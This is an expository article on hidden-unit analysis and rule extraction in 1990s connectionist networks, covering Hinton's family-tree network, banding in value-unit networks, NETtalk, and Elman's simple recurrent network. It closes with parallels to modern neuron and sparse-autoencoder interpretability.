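# Hidden-unit analysis and rule extraction in 1990s connectionism

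## What connectionists wanted to find inside trained networks

Connectionists model mental processes with networks of simple, neuron-like units joined by weighted connections. Hidden-unit analysis is the attempt to work out what such a network has learned by examining the units between its input and output. Rule extraction is the attempt to express what the network has learned in symbols, such as if-then rules. Both developed between about 1986 and 2000, on networks that were tiny by present standards. Some were small enough for every weight to fit in one printed figure.

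The most ambitious reason for analyzing trained networks concerned the theory of mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists of the late twentieth century hoped to explain thought without formal rules of inference and sentence-like representations. A network that performed a task without programmed rules helped their case only a little while nobody could say what it had in place of the rules. Researchers also hoped to learn about the brain. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in a chapter of *Perspectives in Memory Research*, pointed out that almost nothing was known about how many cortical neurons represent a letter or a speech sound, or how far the groups of neurons for different sounds overlap. They could study the same questions in an artificial network that turned letters into sounds, where they could measure every unit, although they granted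 that their networks were much too simple to be literal models of the human speech areas.

Engineers had the more practical worry that users would have little reason to trust an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice such as a medical diagnosis, if they could not see the grounds for its advice. Some researchers also hoped for scientific discovery. A network trained on measurements might have picked up a regularity in the world that no scientist had noticed, and a readable description of the network would reveal it.

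### Hidden units and backpropagation

In a feedforward network activity travels in one direction, from input to output. With one hidden layer the whole computation takes two lines:

h = s(W x + b)

y = s(V h + c)

Here x is the list of input values. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on its connection (an entry of W), sums the results, and adds a constant called its bias (an entry of b). It then passes the total z through the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output units do the same to the hidden activities, with their own weights V and biases c. The list of hidden activities, h, is the hidden state. For a network with ten hidden units, it is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and many of the period's methods were ways of examining a cloud of such points.

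Networks without a hidden layer were already well understood by 1986. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observed that these networks have no internal representation, so they must rely on whatever coding the outside world supplies. The older perceptron had "feature analysers" between input and output, but its designers fixed the connections into them by hand and therefore knew what each one detected.

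Backpropagation changed this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way to train all the weights from examples. For each example the procedure runs the network forward and compares each output y_k with the desired value d_k. The total error is

E = ½ Σ (y_k − d_k)²

summed over output units and examples. The procedure then works backwards by the chain rule. For an output unit the error signal is δ_k = (y_k − d_k) · y_k(1 − y_k), where the second factor is the slope of the logistic function. For hidden unit j the corresponding quantity is

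∂E/∂h_j = Σ_k δ_k V_kj

which adds up the error signals of the output units, each multiplied by the weight from unit j to that output. Multiplying this by the slope at unit j, h_j(1 − h_j), and by the input x_i gives the effect of the weight W_ji on the error, and the procedure moves the weight a small step in the direction that makes the error smaller.

The training examples specify what the output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do. The only information that reaches a hidden unit is whether slightly more or less activity would have reduced the output error. Rumelhart and colleagues remarked that deciding when a hidden unit should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent." Gradient descent determines this, starting from small random weights, so researchers can find out what the units represent only by examining the trained network.

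Their smallest example shows a successful analysis of a trained network. The network had six input units, each set to 0 or 1, and two hidden units. Its output was supposed to turn on when, and only when, the six values were symmetrical about the centre. No single input carries any information about symmetry, so direct connections from input to output cannot solve the task. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the weights into one hidden unit were, in order, 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The weights into the other were almost identical, but with the signs reversed.

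Any symmetrical pattern cancels to zero in both hidden units. Their negative biases then keep them off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. The sizes of the weights on each side of the centre are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side produces a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. Any other input turns on one of the two hidden units, which suppresses the output. One hidden unit responds when the weighted sum of the first half exceeds that of the second half, and the other responds in the opposite case. The task description does not include this comparison. Anyone can check this explanation by hand, which is true of very few networks trained since.

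### Distributed representations

With more hidden units a further difficulty appears. The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Four units are enough to show the difference:

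| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gorilla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A local code would need all four units for these four animals, whereas four on-off units can form sixteen patterns. The layout follows a suggestion by Hinton and colleagues, with the two apes sharing a subpattern (units 1 and 2) and differing in the rest.

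Suppose the four units connect to a fifth that stands for liking onions, with all weights at zero, and the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning raises the weights from the active units, 1 and 3, by 0.5 each. The chimpanzee pattern now sends 1.0 to the onion unit, and the gorilla pattern sends 0.5, although the network has had no training on gorillas. A distributed code generalizes in this way automatically. The dog pattern also sends 0.5 because it shares unit 3, but in this case the effect is interference. If the network then learns that gorillas dislike onions, the weights from units 1 and 4 fall, and after some retraining on chimpanzees, the connection from unit 3 holds most of the knowledge.

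Unit 3 responds to chimpanzees and dogs, which have nothing relevant in common. Among the apes, it separates the chimpanzee from the gorilla, and among the pets, it separates the dog from the cat, so its role depends on what units 1 and 2 are doing. Someone who records from unit 3 alone may miss this and look for a feature that chimpanzees and dogs share. The network also doesn't store the fact about onions in any one place, since each weight helps to store several facts.

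In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton (1989) warned that whether a representation is "local" or "distributed" depends on the terms of the language used to describe it. The code in the table is distributed relative to the names of animals, but units 1 and 2 are a local code relative to a language with the words "ape" and "pet". Hinton added that one can always invent a language relative to which a given network uses local representations. Much hidden-unit analysis amounts to a search for such a language, but an invented one may be useless.

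A network that uses distributed codes can also divide labour among modules. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart expected different modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called these representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale."

### Simple recurrent networks

A feedforward network treats every input afresh, which is a handicap with language, where the meaning of a word depends on the words before it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, developed an earlier proposal by Michael Jordan into what became known as the simple recurrent network, or SRN. At each time step t it computes

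h(t) = s(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

The term W x(t) is the effect of the current input, such as the current word. U h(t−1) is the effect of the network's hidden state one step earlier, where U holds a weight from every hidden unit to every hidden unit. The biases b set how active each unit is without other input, and s is again the logistic function. Another layer of weights turns h(t) into an output, as in the feedforward case.

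Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland explain that the network copies the activities of its hidden units onto "context units", which serve as additional inputs at the next time step. Backpropagation trains the forward connections, including those from the context units, but it treats the previous state as a fixed input and does not carry the error back through earlier time steps.

A network with a single hidden unit shows the effect. Its input weight is 4, its recurrent weight is 4 and its bias is −6. If the input is 1 and the previous state was close to 1, the total is about 2 and the new state is about 0.88. If the input is 1 and the previous state was close to 0, the total is about −2 and the new state is about 0.12. The same word can therefore produce a different state every time it occurs, so anyone interpreting an SRN has to ask what a state retains of the past as well as which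 input produced it.

### Decomposition and localization

Asking what a network has learned often means asking what its parts are and what they do. Philosophers of biology have developed terms for this kind of question. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) identifies two strategies that biologists usually combine to explain complicated systems. Decomposition divides the system into parts and its activity into operations, and localization assigns the operations to the parts. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel calls a model mechanistic if it identifies components and attributes specific tasks to them.

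Both strategies rest on an assumption that may be false. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He argued that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. His example was a well-insulated building whose thick-walled rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms, and from then on one thermometer per room is enough. A table of the heat flow between every pair of cubicles would have its large numbers in blocks, one for each room.

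The matrix U of an SRN resembles Simon's table. If its large entries fell into blocks, the network would divide into groups of hidden units that one could study separately. But the training procedure described above does not favour blocks, and every hidden unit can affect every other.

Bechtel and Richardson's work supplies three categories for the possible outcomes, and which of them fits trained networks has remained in dispute.

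- **Simple localization** assigns a whole capacity of the system to one part, as when someone explains that a torch shines because of its bulb. *Discovering Complexity* calls this "direct localization".
- **Complex localization** divides the capacity into different operations and assigns each to a part. In a washing machine a valve lets in water, an element heats it, a motor turns the drum and a pump empties it, and none of these parts does the washing.
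- **An integrated system** is one whose behaviour depends so much on interaction that its parts have no separable functions. In a stone arch each stone stays up because of the others, and although taking out any one of them brings down the arch, it would be a mistake to conclude that the missing stone had been doing the holding.

Simple localization explains less than it seems to. In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, a commentary on Bechtel and Richardson, Ylikoski notes that it identifies what produces an effect but not how, so the same question arises again one level down. He also thinks a failed localization can be more informative than a successful one, because researchers can learn something about how the system is organized from the way it fails. On his account, complex localization requires less than critics suppose. The components must make sense when studied separately,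 but a component can be spread over several places and serve several functions, and the processing need not run in a straight line.

A pattern spread over fifty hidden units could still count as a part of a network, provided it did an identifiable job. Other philosophers doubt that explanation must involve identifying such parts. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition.

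### Candidate parts

The parts of a torch are obvious, but it is an open question whether a trained network's units and weights are the parts that have functions. Connectionist researchers tried at least six candidates, and each of the main cases uses one of them.

| Candidate part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Unit | A single hidden unit, with its weights and its responses to different inputs |
| Cluster | A group of hidden states that lie close together |
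| Direction | A weighted combination of hidden units, along which hidden states vary |
| Contribution | A hidden unit's activation multiplied by its weight to an output unit |
| Rule | A symbolic statement, such as an if-then condition, that describes some of what the network does |
| Automaton state | A region of hidden states that the researcher treats as one state of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols |

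Units, clusters and rules differ in how directly they correspond to parts of the network. A unit is an actual part of the network, or at least of the program that simulates it, while a cluster exists only relative to a set of inputs and a measure of similarity. A rule may correctly describe the network's answers without corresponding to anything inside it. To show that a proposed part affects the output, a researcher would ideally change it and see whether the output changes as predicted.

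In the literature on rule extraction, "decompositional" has a much narrower meaning than "decomposition" has in philosophy. A decompositional method builds its rules unit by unit from the network's weights, while a "pedagogical" method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A decompositional method treats individual units as the parts from the start, and it can produce an accurate set of rules even if the network's real functional parts, supposing it has any, do not correspond to individual units.

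## Reading single hidden units: family trees and logic problems

The most direct way to analyze a trained network is to examine what each hidden unit responds to individually. This works if the units have learned properties that people can name. Two networks seemed to have such units, one that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships and one that researchers at the University of Alberta trained on logic problems.

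### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees are isomorphic, so every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and had to turn on the output units for the right people, here Colin's aunts Margaret and Jennifer. With twelve relations, from father and mother to nephew and niece, the two trees give 104 such questions.

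Each person and each relation had its own input unit. This coding made every pair of people equally different, so nothing in the input indicated that Colin was English or young. The 24 person units fed a layer of six hidden units, and the 12 relation units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve units, which led through six more to 24 output units, one per person. Six units were too few for each person to have their own, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern of activity across those units.

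The person layer is unusually easy to read because only one person unit is on at a time. A hidden unit's response to Colin therefore depends on a single weight, apart from any bias. This let Hinton print the 24 weights into each unit as its complete "receptive field", with the English people in the top row and their Italian counterparts directly below. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so counterparts had very similar codes. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Hinton did not label units 3, 4 and 5.

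None of the six person units encoded a person's sex, because the relation alone determines the sex of the answer. "Aunt", for example, means the answer is female whatever the sex of the person in the question, and one of the six relation units did nothing but predict the sex of the answer. Hinton thought that a relation such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex. Hidden units can lack a property that is obvious from the family tree if encoding it doesn't help the network do the task.

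These labels explain much of how the network reaches an answer. Colin's code marks him as English and in the youngest generation. "Aunt" calls for a woman one generation up, which leaves Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, and the network only has to rule out Victoria, his mother. Hinton called a step of this kind a micro-inference. A unit uses some features of the person and the relation to infer some features of the answer, and the same unit does this for many different facts. But his labels cover only the layers that encode the inputs. He did not identify particular micro-inferences in the central units, which have to combine the features, so in Bechtel and Richardson's terms he had found some of the network's parts but few of its operations.

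Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions and held out the other four. After 1,500 sweeps it answered all 100 correctly. He trained it twice, from different random starting weights, and one network got all four held-out questions right while the other got three. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. Simple correlations between people would have led to wrong answers, because the person in each held-out question had appeared in training only with other people as answers. In every test case the outputs also tended slightly towards the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as expected if the two families shared a code.

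Seven correct answers out of eight is decent evidence that the network had learned the structure of the families, although four questions make a small test. The score is much weaker evidence for the label on any one unit. To show that unit 2 supplied the generation, Hinton would have had to change its activity and see whether the network then answered with people from another generation.

Another reason the units were readable is that Hinton used weight decay, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. A weight that did little to reduce the error shrank toward zero, so the final size of a weight indicated how useful it was. Without decay, the network reached negligible error after 573 sweeps, and Hinton trained the version with decay for 1,500. He noted that decay can split one job between two similar units. It penalizes the sum of the squared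 weights, and the penalty for two weights of w/2 is w²/4 + w²/4 = w²/2, half the penalty for one weight of w. So although decay removes irrelevant weights, it can work against having one unit per feature.

### Bands in the logic network

Hinton's method depends on inputs that activate one unit at a time. With inputs that combine several properties, a researcher can record each unit's activity instead. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) did this in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, using 576 short arguments that William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had devised. An example is "If A then B; A; therefore B" (modus ponens). The first premise contained one of three connectives ("if … then", "or", "not both … and"), and the arguments used four letters, with or without "not". The network had fourteen input units, ten hidden units and three output units,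 and had to report each argument's type and whether it was valid.

Its hidden units were "value units", which replace the logistic function with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve of the form e^(−k(z − m)²), where z is the unit's total input. A logistic unit's activity rises with z, whereas a value unit's activity peaks when z equals m and falls toward zero on either side.

Berkeley sets out the analysis step by step in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. After training, the researcher freezes the weights, presents all the training inputs again and records the activity of each hidden unit. The researcher then draws a jittered density plot for each unit. Every input is a dot whose horizontal position is the unit's activity, from 0 to 1, and whose vertical position is random, only to keep the dots from covering one another. In the logic network, the dots gathered into separate vertical stripes,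 or bands, rather than the smear that evenly spread activities would produce.

To define a band, the researcher looks for what its inputs have in common. A unary definite feature is an input bit with the same value throughout the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of bits that are always equal, or always opposite, throughout the band. Hidden unit 8 gave the cleanest result:

| Band | Number of problems | Mean activity | Definite feature |
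|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |

Berkeley called this unit a connective detector but warned that it was not typical. In unit 3, band A held 456 problems at an activity of about zero and had no definite features. Band C held 86 problems in which the first letter of the first premise matched the conclusion and the second letter matched the second premise. Band B held only 12, which satisfied both of these conditions and several more. (The three counts add up to 554, not 576.) Definite features in small bands are somewhat suspect because they can arise by chance. Any two inputs will satisfy the definition, because each bit either has the same value in both or differs between them, and any two bits that differ are perfectly correlated.

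The rules came from combinations of bands. All valid modus ponens problems produced the same pattern across the ten units, with units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the others in band A. Berkeley collected the definite features of these bands and obtained four conditions:

- The first letter of the first premise is the same as the letter in the second premise.
- The second letter of the first premise is the same as the letter in the conclusion.
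- The first letter and the second premise are both negated or both unnegated.
- The connective is "if … then".

The textbook rule has a fifth condition, that the second letter and the conclusion agree in negation. Berkeley explained that the training set was so restricted that the network never needed this condition. But "If A then B; A; therefore not B" satisfies all four of the network's conditions and is invalid. The four conditions describe what the network did with 576 problems, and calling them modus ponens suggests that they would also work on other problems.

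The rules in a second network worked largely by elimination. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, trained a network with four hidden value units to tell edible from inedible mushrooms, using 8,124 descriptions. Of the 4,208 edible cases, 4,064 fell into the lowest band of all four units. The network classified these as edible because its units detected no features of poisonous mushrooms in them. The other 144 fell into three other combinations of bands, with 48 in each.

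### Whether the task or the activation function makes the bands

Bands would be less interesting if a Gaussian unit produced them whatever it had learned. The following numbers show how much the activation function can contribute. Suppose that a unit's total inputs fall into five groups, and take a Gaussian with k = 1 and m = 0:

| Total input z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian unit | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
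| Logistic unit | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The logistic unit keeps the five groups apart and in order. The Gaussian unit turns them into three bands, two of which mix inputs from opposite sides of the peak. It also maps every total input far from the peak to nearly zero, so total inputs spread evenly from 3 to 10 would still form a tight band there. This probably explains many of the bands without definite features, which Berkeley and his colleagues commonly found near zero.

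A band in the middle of the range is harder to dismiss as a product of the activation function alone. At an activity of 0.82 the Gaussian curve is steep, so small differences in total input would spread the dots out. For 192 different problems to fall close together there, the weights must bring their total inputs close to one value, or to two values equally far from the peak. Inputs made of zeros and ones help by limiting the possible sums, but training still has to find weights that bring those sums together.

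The 1995 study did include a comparison with standard networks of logistic units. It did not find that bands were typical of those networks, according to Dawson and Medler, who mention the comparison in one parenthetical sentence and give no figures. Berkeley states that the method was designed specifically for value units. The comparison shows that the choice of unit matters, but not why. The two kinds of network may learn different weights, or they may sort the problems in similar ways and differ only in how visible the sorting is. Plots of the total inputs would help to distinguish these explanations, since they leave out the activation function. Gunay (2000), in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, mentions such plots as an option but reports no comparison. The Alberta group's later studies of mushrooms and kinship used value units again, so they don't show which explanation is right.

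Bands can reveal real groupings of the inputs, but clear bands are partly a product of the Gaussian unit, and researchers can't expect them in the logistic networks that most connectionists used.

### What a band means to the rest of the network

Even a well-defined band may affect the network's output less than a reader of the plot would assume. Unit 8's activity differs by only 0.08 between "or" and "if … then". An output unit multiplies that difference by one weight and adds it to the signals from nine other units, so the band alone does not show whether the output unit uses the distinction.

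The researchers came to disagree about this. In 1988 the philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had proposed that the activities of single units are "subsymbols", constituents of symbols that take part in numerical rather than symbolic operations. Berkeley replied that the activities of unit 8 stood for connectives, much as symbols do, and suggested that connectionist networks might be symbolic systems. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) called this conclusion premature and used a version of Hinton's task to argue against it.

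Piercey and Dawson's network answered 312 questions about six families with the same tree. Most of the bands in its six hidden units stood for groups of people, often defined with an "or". When the question was "Who is Victoria's father?", one unit's band stood for every male answer and another's for either parent of a certain woman. No single band identified Victoria's father, but his was the only position in the tree that belonged to all the groups. If the question asked for her mother instead, only one unit moved to a different band, and the overlap shifted to her mother. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, meaning that the units' broad, overlapping responses are precise only in combination.

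Two units looked much more like Berkeley's connective detector, because they responded only to which family the question was about. Unit 4 had a band for family 5 alone. Piercey and Dawson argued that without unit 0, unit 4 could not have produced the right family at the output, but they described this as a hypothetical case and did not report removing unit 0. The label "family 5" correctly describes the inputs that fall into the band, but the output depends on unit 4 in combination with unit 0.

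Piercey and Dawson's network is a poorer test than Hinton's of whether a network can discover properties for itself. Their input bits already encoded family, sex and generation, whereas Hinton deliberately kept such clues out of his inputs. They also trained on all 312 questions, leaving none for testing. But their objection is about how the output units use the bands, so it does not depend on the network having discovered those properties.

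### Single neurons in language models

Later researchers looked for meanings in single units of much larger networks, including language models, where the units are usually called neurons. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) cites many studies, on models from BERT to GPT, that found neurons whose activity correlates with meanings in the data. Such a correlation is harder to interpret than the weights in Hinton's figure. Hinton could check a unit against all 24 people, and the Alberta group could check one against all 576 problems, but nobody can list every text that a language model might receive. A neuron that looks like a detector for one topic may therefore respond just as strongly to something else the researcher never tried.

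Many neurons do respond to unrelated contexts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes polysemanticity as the problem that individual neurons become active in contexts so different in meaning that no single explanation covers them. Banding would not separate unrelated contexts that produced the same level of activity. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern over many of them. This is a distributed representation in the 1980s sense, and looking at one neuron presents the same difficulty as recording only the unit shared by chimpanzees and dogs. Researchers have usually responded by training sparse autoencoders to find directions across many neurons, and analyzing those directions instead of single neurons.

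Transluce, an AI research organization, has claimed that circuits in language models are sparse in the neuron basis, which means that a small share of the neurons can account for a given behaviour without being translated into other directions. If this holds up, it removes one reason for abandoning neurons, the fear that every behaviour is spread over nearly all of them. The claim is compatible with polysemanticity, because a neuron can belong to a small circuit for one task and to quite different circuits for others. Its label would then have to specify the task as well as the neuron.

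## Clustering hidden states: NETtalk and Elman's word-prediction network

If a hidden unit's role depends on the other units' activity, researchers can compare whole hidden states instead of labelling individual units. Hierarchical cluster analysis does this by turning the distances between hidden states into a tree. Two of the period's main examples are NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, and Elman's simple recurrent network, which he trained to predict the next word.

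### Building a tree from four hidden states

Suppose that a network with two hidden units has these states after reading four words:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| see | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| eat | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The procedure first computes the distance between every pair of states, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. "Boy" and "dog" are 0.2 apart, the smallest of the six distances, so the procedure merges them into a group. The next smallest distance is 0.3, between "see" and "eat", so it merges them too.

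Two groups remain, and the distances between their members range from 0.78 ("dog" and "eat") to 1.13 ("boy" and "see"). The researcher therefore needs a rule for the distance between groups. Complete linkage uses the largest distance, single linkage uses the smallest, and average linkage uses the mean (0.96). The last merge joins the two groups, and the finished tree shows each merge at a height equal to its distance. Under complete linkage, the heights are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.13.

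The procedure will build a tree from any data, so the jump from 0.3 to 1.13 suggests two real groups but does not establish them. For example, a single hidden unit might have four almost evenly spaced activities of 0, 0.30, 0.61 and 0.93. Complete linkage merges the first two at 0.30, the last two at 0.32, and the two pairs at 0.93. The resulting tree has the same shape as the tree of words and also has a large jump, although the data contain no gap separating two groups. Single linkage would merge the four values at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, with no sign of two groups.

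The researcher supplies the labels on the branches, writing "nouns" after seeing "boy" and "dog" grouped together. The distances also count every hidden unit equally, including any whose weights to the output are close to zero.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, a feedforward network that receives seven letters at a time and is trained to produce the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, for the letters of the alphabet, punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. The network has 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The output units encode features of the sound, such as voicing and position in the mouth, along with stress and syllable boundaries. The version they analyzed got 95% of the sounds right on a training set of 1,000 common words.

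Examining hidden units one at a time revealed little about how NETtalk worked. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any one input. A few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one spelling-to-sound regularity.

They therefore looked at letter-to-sound correspondences, treating hard "c" and soft "c", for example, as two items. For each of the 79 correspondences in the training words, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit over all occurrences. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers, which they clustered using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Among the vowels, the letter was the next most important factor, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

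Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not find units with the same function in different networks. But the three trees had the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. They concluded that the properties these networks share belong to groups of units. They suggested that the same might hold for the cortex, in which case the detailed wiring between neurons would reveal little about function.

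This is good evidence that different sets of weights can sort the inputs in the same way, but weaker evidence that NETtalk learned the difference between vowels and consonants by itself, because the output code already contained it. Six output units stood for types of consonant, such as stops and nasals, and three for the height of a vowel. The network could hardly have produced the right outputs without giving vowels and consonants different hidden states. The grouping of vowels by letter does not come from the output code, but the input code favours it. Each letter has its own unit in the middle position, which sends the same signals to the hidden layer whenever that letter occurs there.

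### Elman's 29 words

The inputs and targets of the word-prediction network, by contrast, contained no information about categories. Elman wrote a program that filled in sentence templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of destruction and a breakable object ("woman smash plate"). From 29 words it generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words. He joined them without breaks into one stream of 27,534 words (the paper also gives this figure as 27,354 and 27,454). Each word had its own input unit, like the people in Hinton's family trees. The network had 31 input units and 31 output units, including two spares in each set, and 150 hidden units. It went through the stream six times, predicting the next word at each step.

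No network could predict every word correctly, since several words can follow "woman". Elman therefore worked out the true probabilities of the next word, by counting what came next in all the sentences that were identical up to that point. He compared them with the network's outputs using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The cosine is 1 if the outputs are in the same proportions as the probabilities, and 0 if the network activates only words that cannot occur. The mean was 0.916, so the network had learned a good deal about which words can follow which.

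To find out how, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden state at every word. He averaged all the states for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The tree divided first into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided into those that require a direct object, those that can take one and those that never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food formed separate groups. These are largely the classes from which the program built the sentences, although the network had received only the words in order. Elman noted that the network had no access to what the categories mean, since nothing connected the words to the world.

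He then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a new set of 10,000 sentences and repeated the analysis with the weights still frozen. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Elman compared this to the way people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context.

### Plate's warning

In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such a tree even in an untrained network. An SRN's hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. The averages for "boy" and "girl" therefore reflect similar mixtures of contexts, which makes them similar even without training.

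The SRN equation shows how this works. Small starting weights keep each unit's total input z near zero, where the logistic function is almost a straight line, s(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The average hidden state over all occurrences of a word w is then roughly

mean h(w) ≈ 1/2 + (W_w + U m_w + b)/4

Here W_w is the list of weights from that word's input unit, and m_w is the average hidden state just before the word. In an untrained network W_w is random, which puts all the words at roughly equal distances from one another, so it creates no categories. But two words that follow the same words have the same m_w, and multiplying it by the recurrent weights U gives the same result for both, even if U is random too. Any category that can be distinguished by the words that precede it can therefore appear in the tree, provided the recurrent weights are large enough for this effect to stand out from the random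 differences in W_w.

The footnote also recommended clustering the individual states to check whether the occurrences of each word stay together. Elman did this with the whole stream. The result was too large to print, but he reported that it had the same tree structure, with each word's branch dividing further into its separate occurrences. No occurrence fell into another word's branch.

This shows that the tree did not come from averaging alone. It does not rule out an untrained network, because an untrained network can pass the same check. Imagine one whose state keeps a trace of the current word and a weaker trace of the previous word. Four entries of the state stand for "boy", "girl", "see" and "chase" as the current word, with a 1 for the word present. Four more stand for the previous word, with a 0.5. Each noun follows each verb equally often, and each verb follows each noun equally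 often. The distances are as follows:

| Words compared | Between averages | Between individual states |
|---|---|---|
| "boy" and "boy" | 0 | 0 or 0.71 |
| "boy" and "girl" | 1.41 | 1.41 or 1.58 |
| "boy" and "see" | 1.50 | 1.58 |

Clustering the averages groups the nouns together and the verbs together, as Plate expected. But every individual state is also closest to the other states of its own word, because they share that word's trace. Clustering the individual states with average linkage again separates the nouns from the verbs, so this network passes the check without having learned anything.

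The "zog" test does not settle the matter either, because "zog" appeared in the same contexts as "man" and would have done so in an untrained network too. If the code for "zog" used one of the spare input units, training never changed the weights from that unit, because its input was always 0 during training. The position of "zog" in the tree would then depend entirely on its contexts.

The intransitive verbs had their own group in the tree, which suggests that training shaped it. In the templates, intransitive verbs such as "sleep" and perception verbs such as "smell" both follow only human nouns, but they differ in what comes next. The network gets information about what comes next only by being trained to predict it. Measuring how much training shaped the tree would require clustering the same network's states before training, and Elman reported no such comparison.

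Later work on untrained recurrent networks supports Plate's general point. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that networks with small starting weights have meaningful clusters before training. These clusters correspond to Markov prediction contexts, groups of histories that end in the same few symbols. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* calls this an architectural bias, a term it takes from Christiansen and Chater (1999).

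The reason is that small weights make a network lose information about earlier words. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so when two different hidden states receive the same next word, the distance between them is multiplied by at most ‖U‖/4, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. With ‖U‖ = 2, the distance at least halves at every step, and after three shared words it is at most an eighth of its original size. Histories with the same recent words therefore produce hidden states that are close together, and Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén report that researchers can extract predictive models from untrained networks of this kind. The same effect also matters for later attempts to interpret clusters as the states of an automaton.

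NETtalk's tree may have a similar weakness. Vowels usually stand next to consonants, so the averages for different vowels contain similar mixtures of neighbouring letters, and an untrained NETtalk might show some of the same split. Agreement between the three networks would not reveal this weakness, because all three received the same words, and a pattern that comes from the words would appear in each network whatever its starting weights.

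### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem has returned with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To label the directions, researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate each one, then test how well the description predicts where else that direction is active. A high score looks like evidence that the network under study has learned the described feature.

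Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights, including one in which they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell nearly to chance in a control that gave each token (a word or piece of a word) a new random input vector every time it occurred. This suggests that much of the score depends on each token having a consistent input vector, which plays the same part as W_w in Elman's network.

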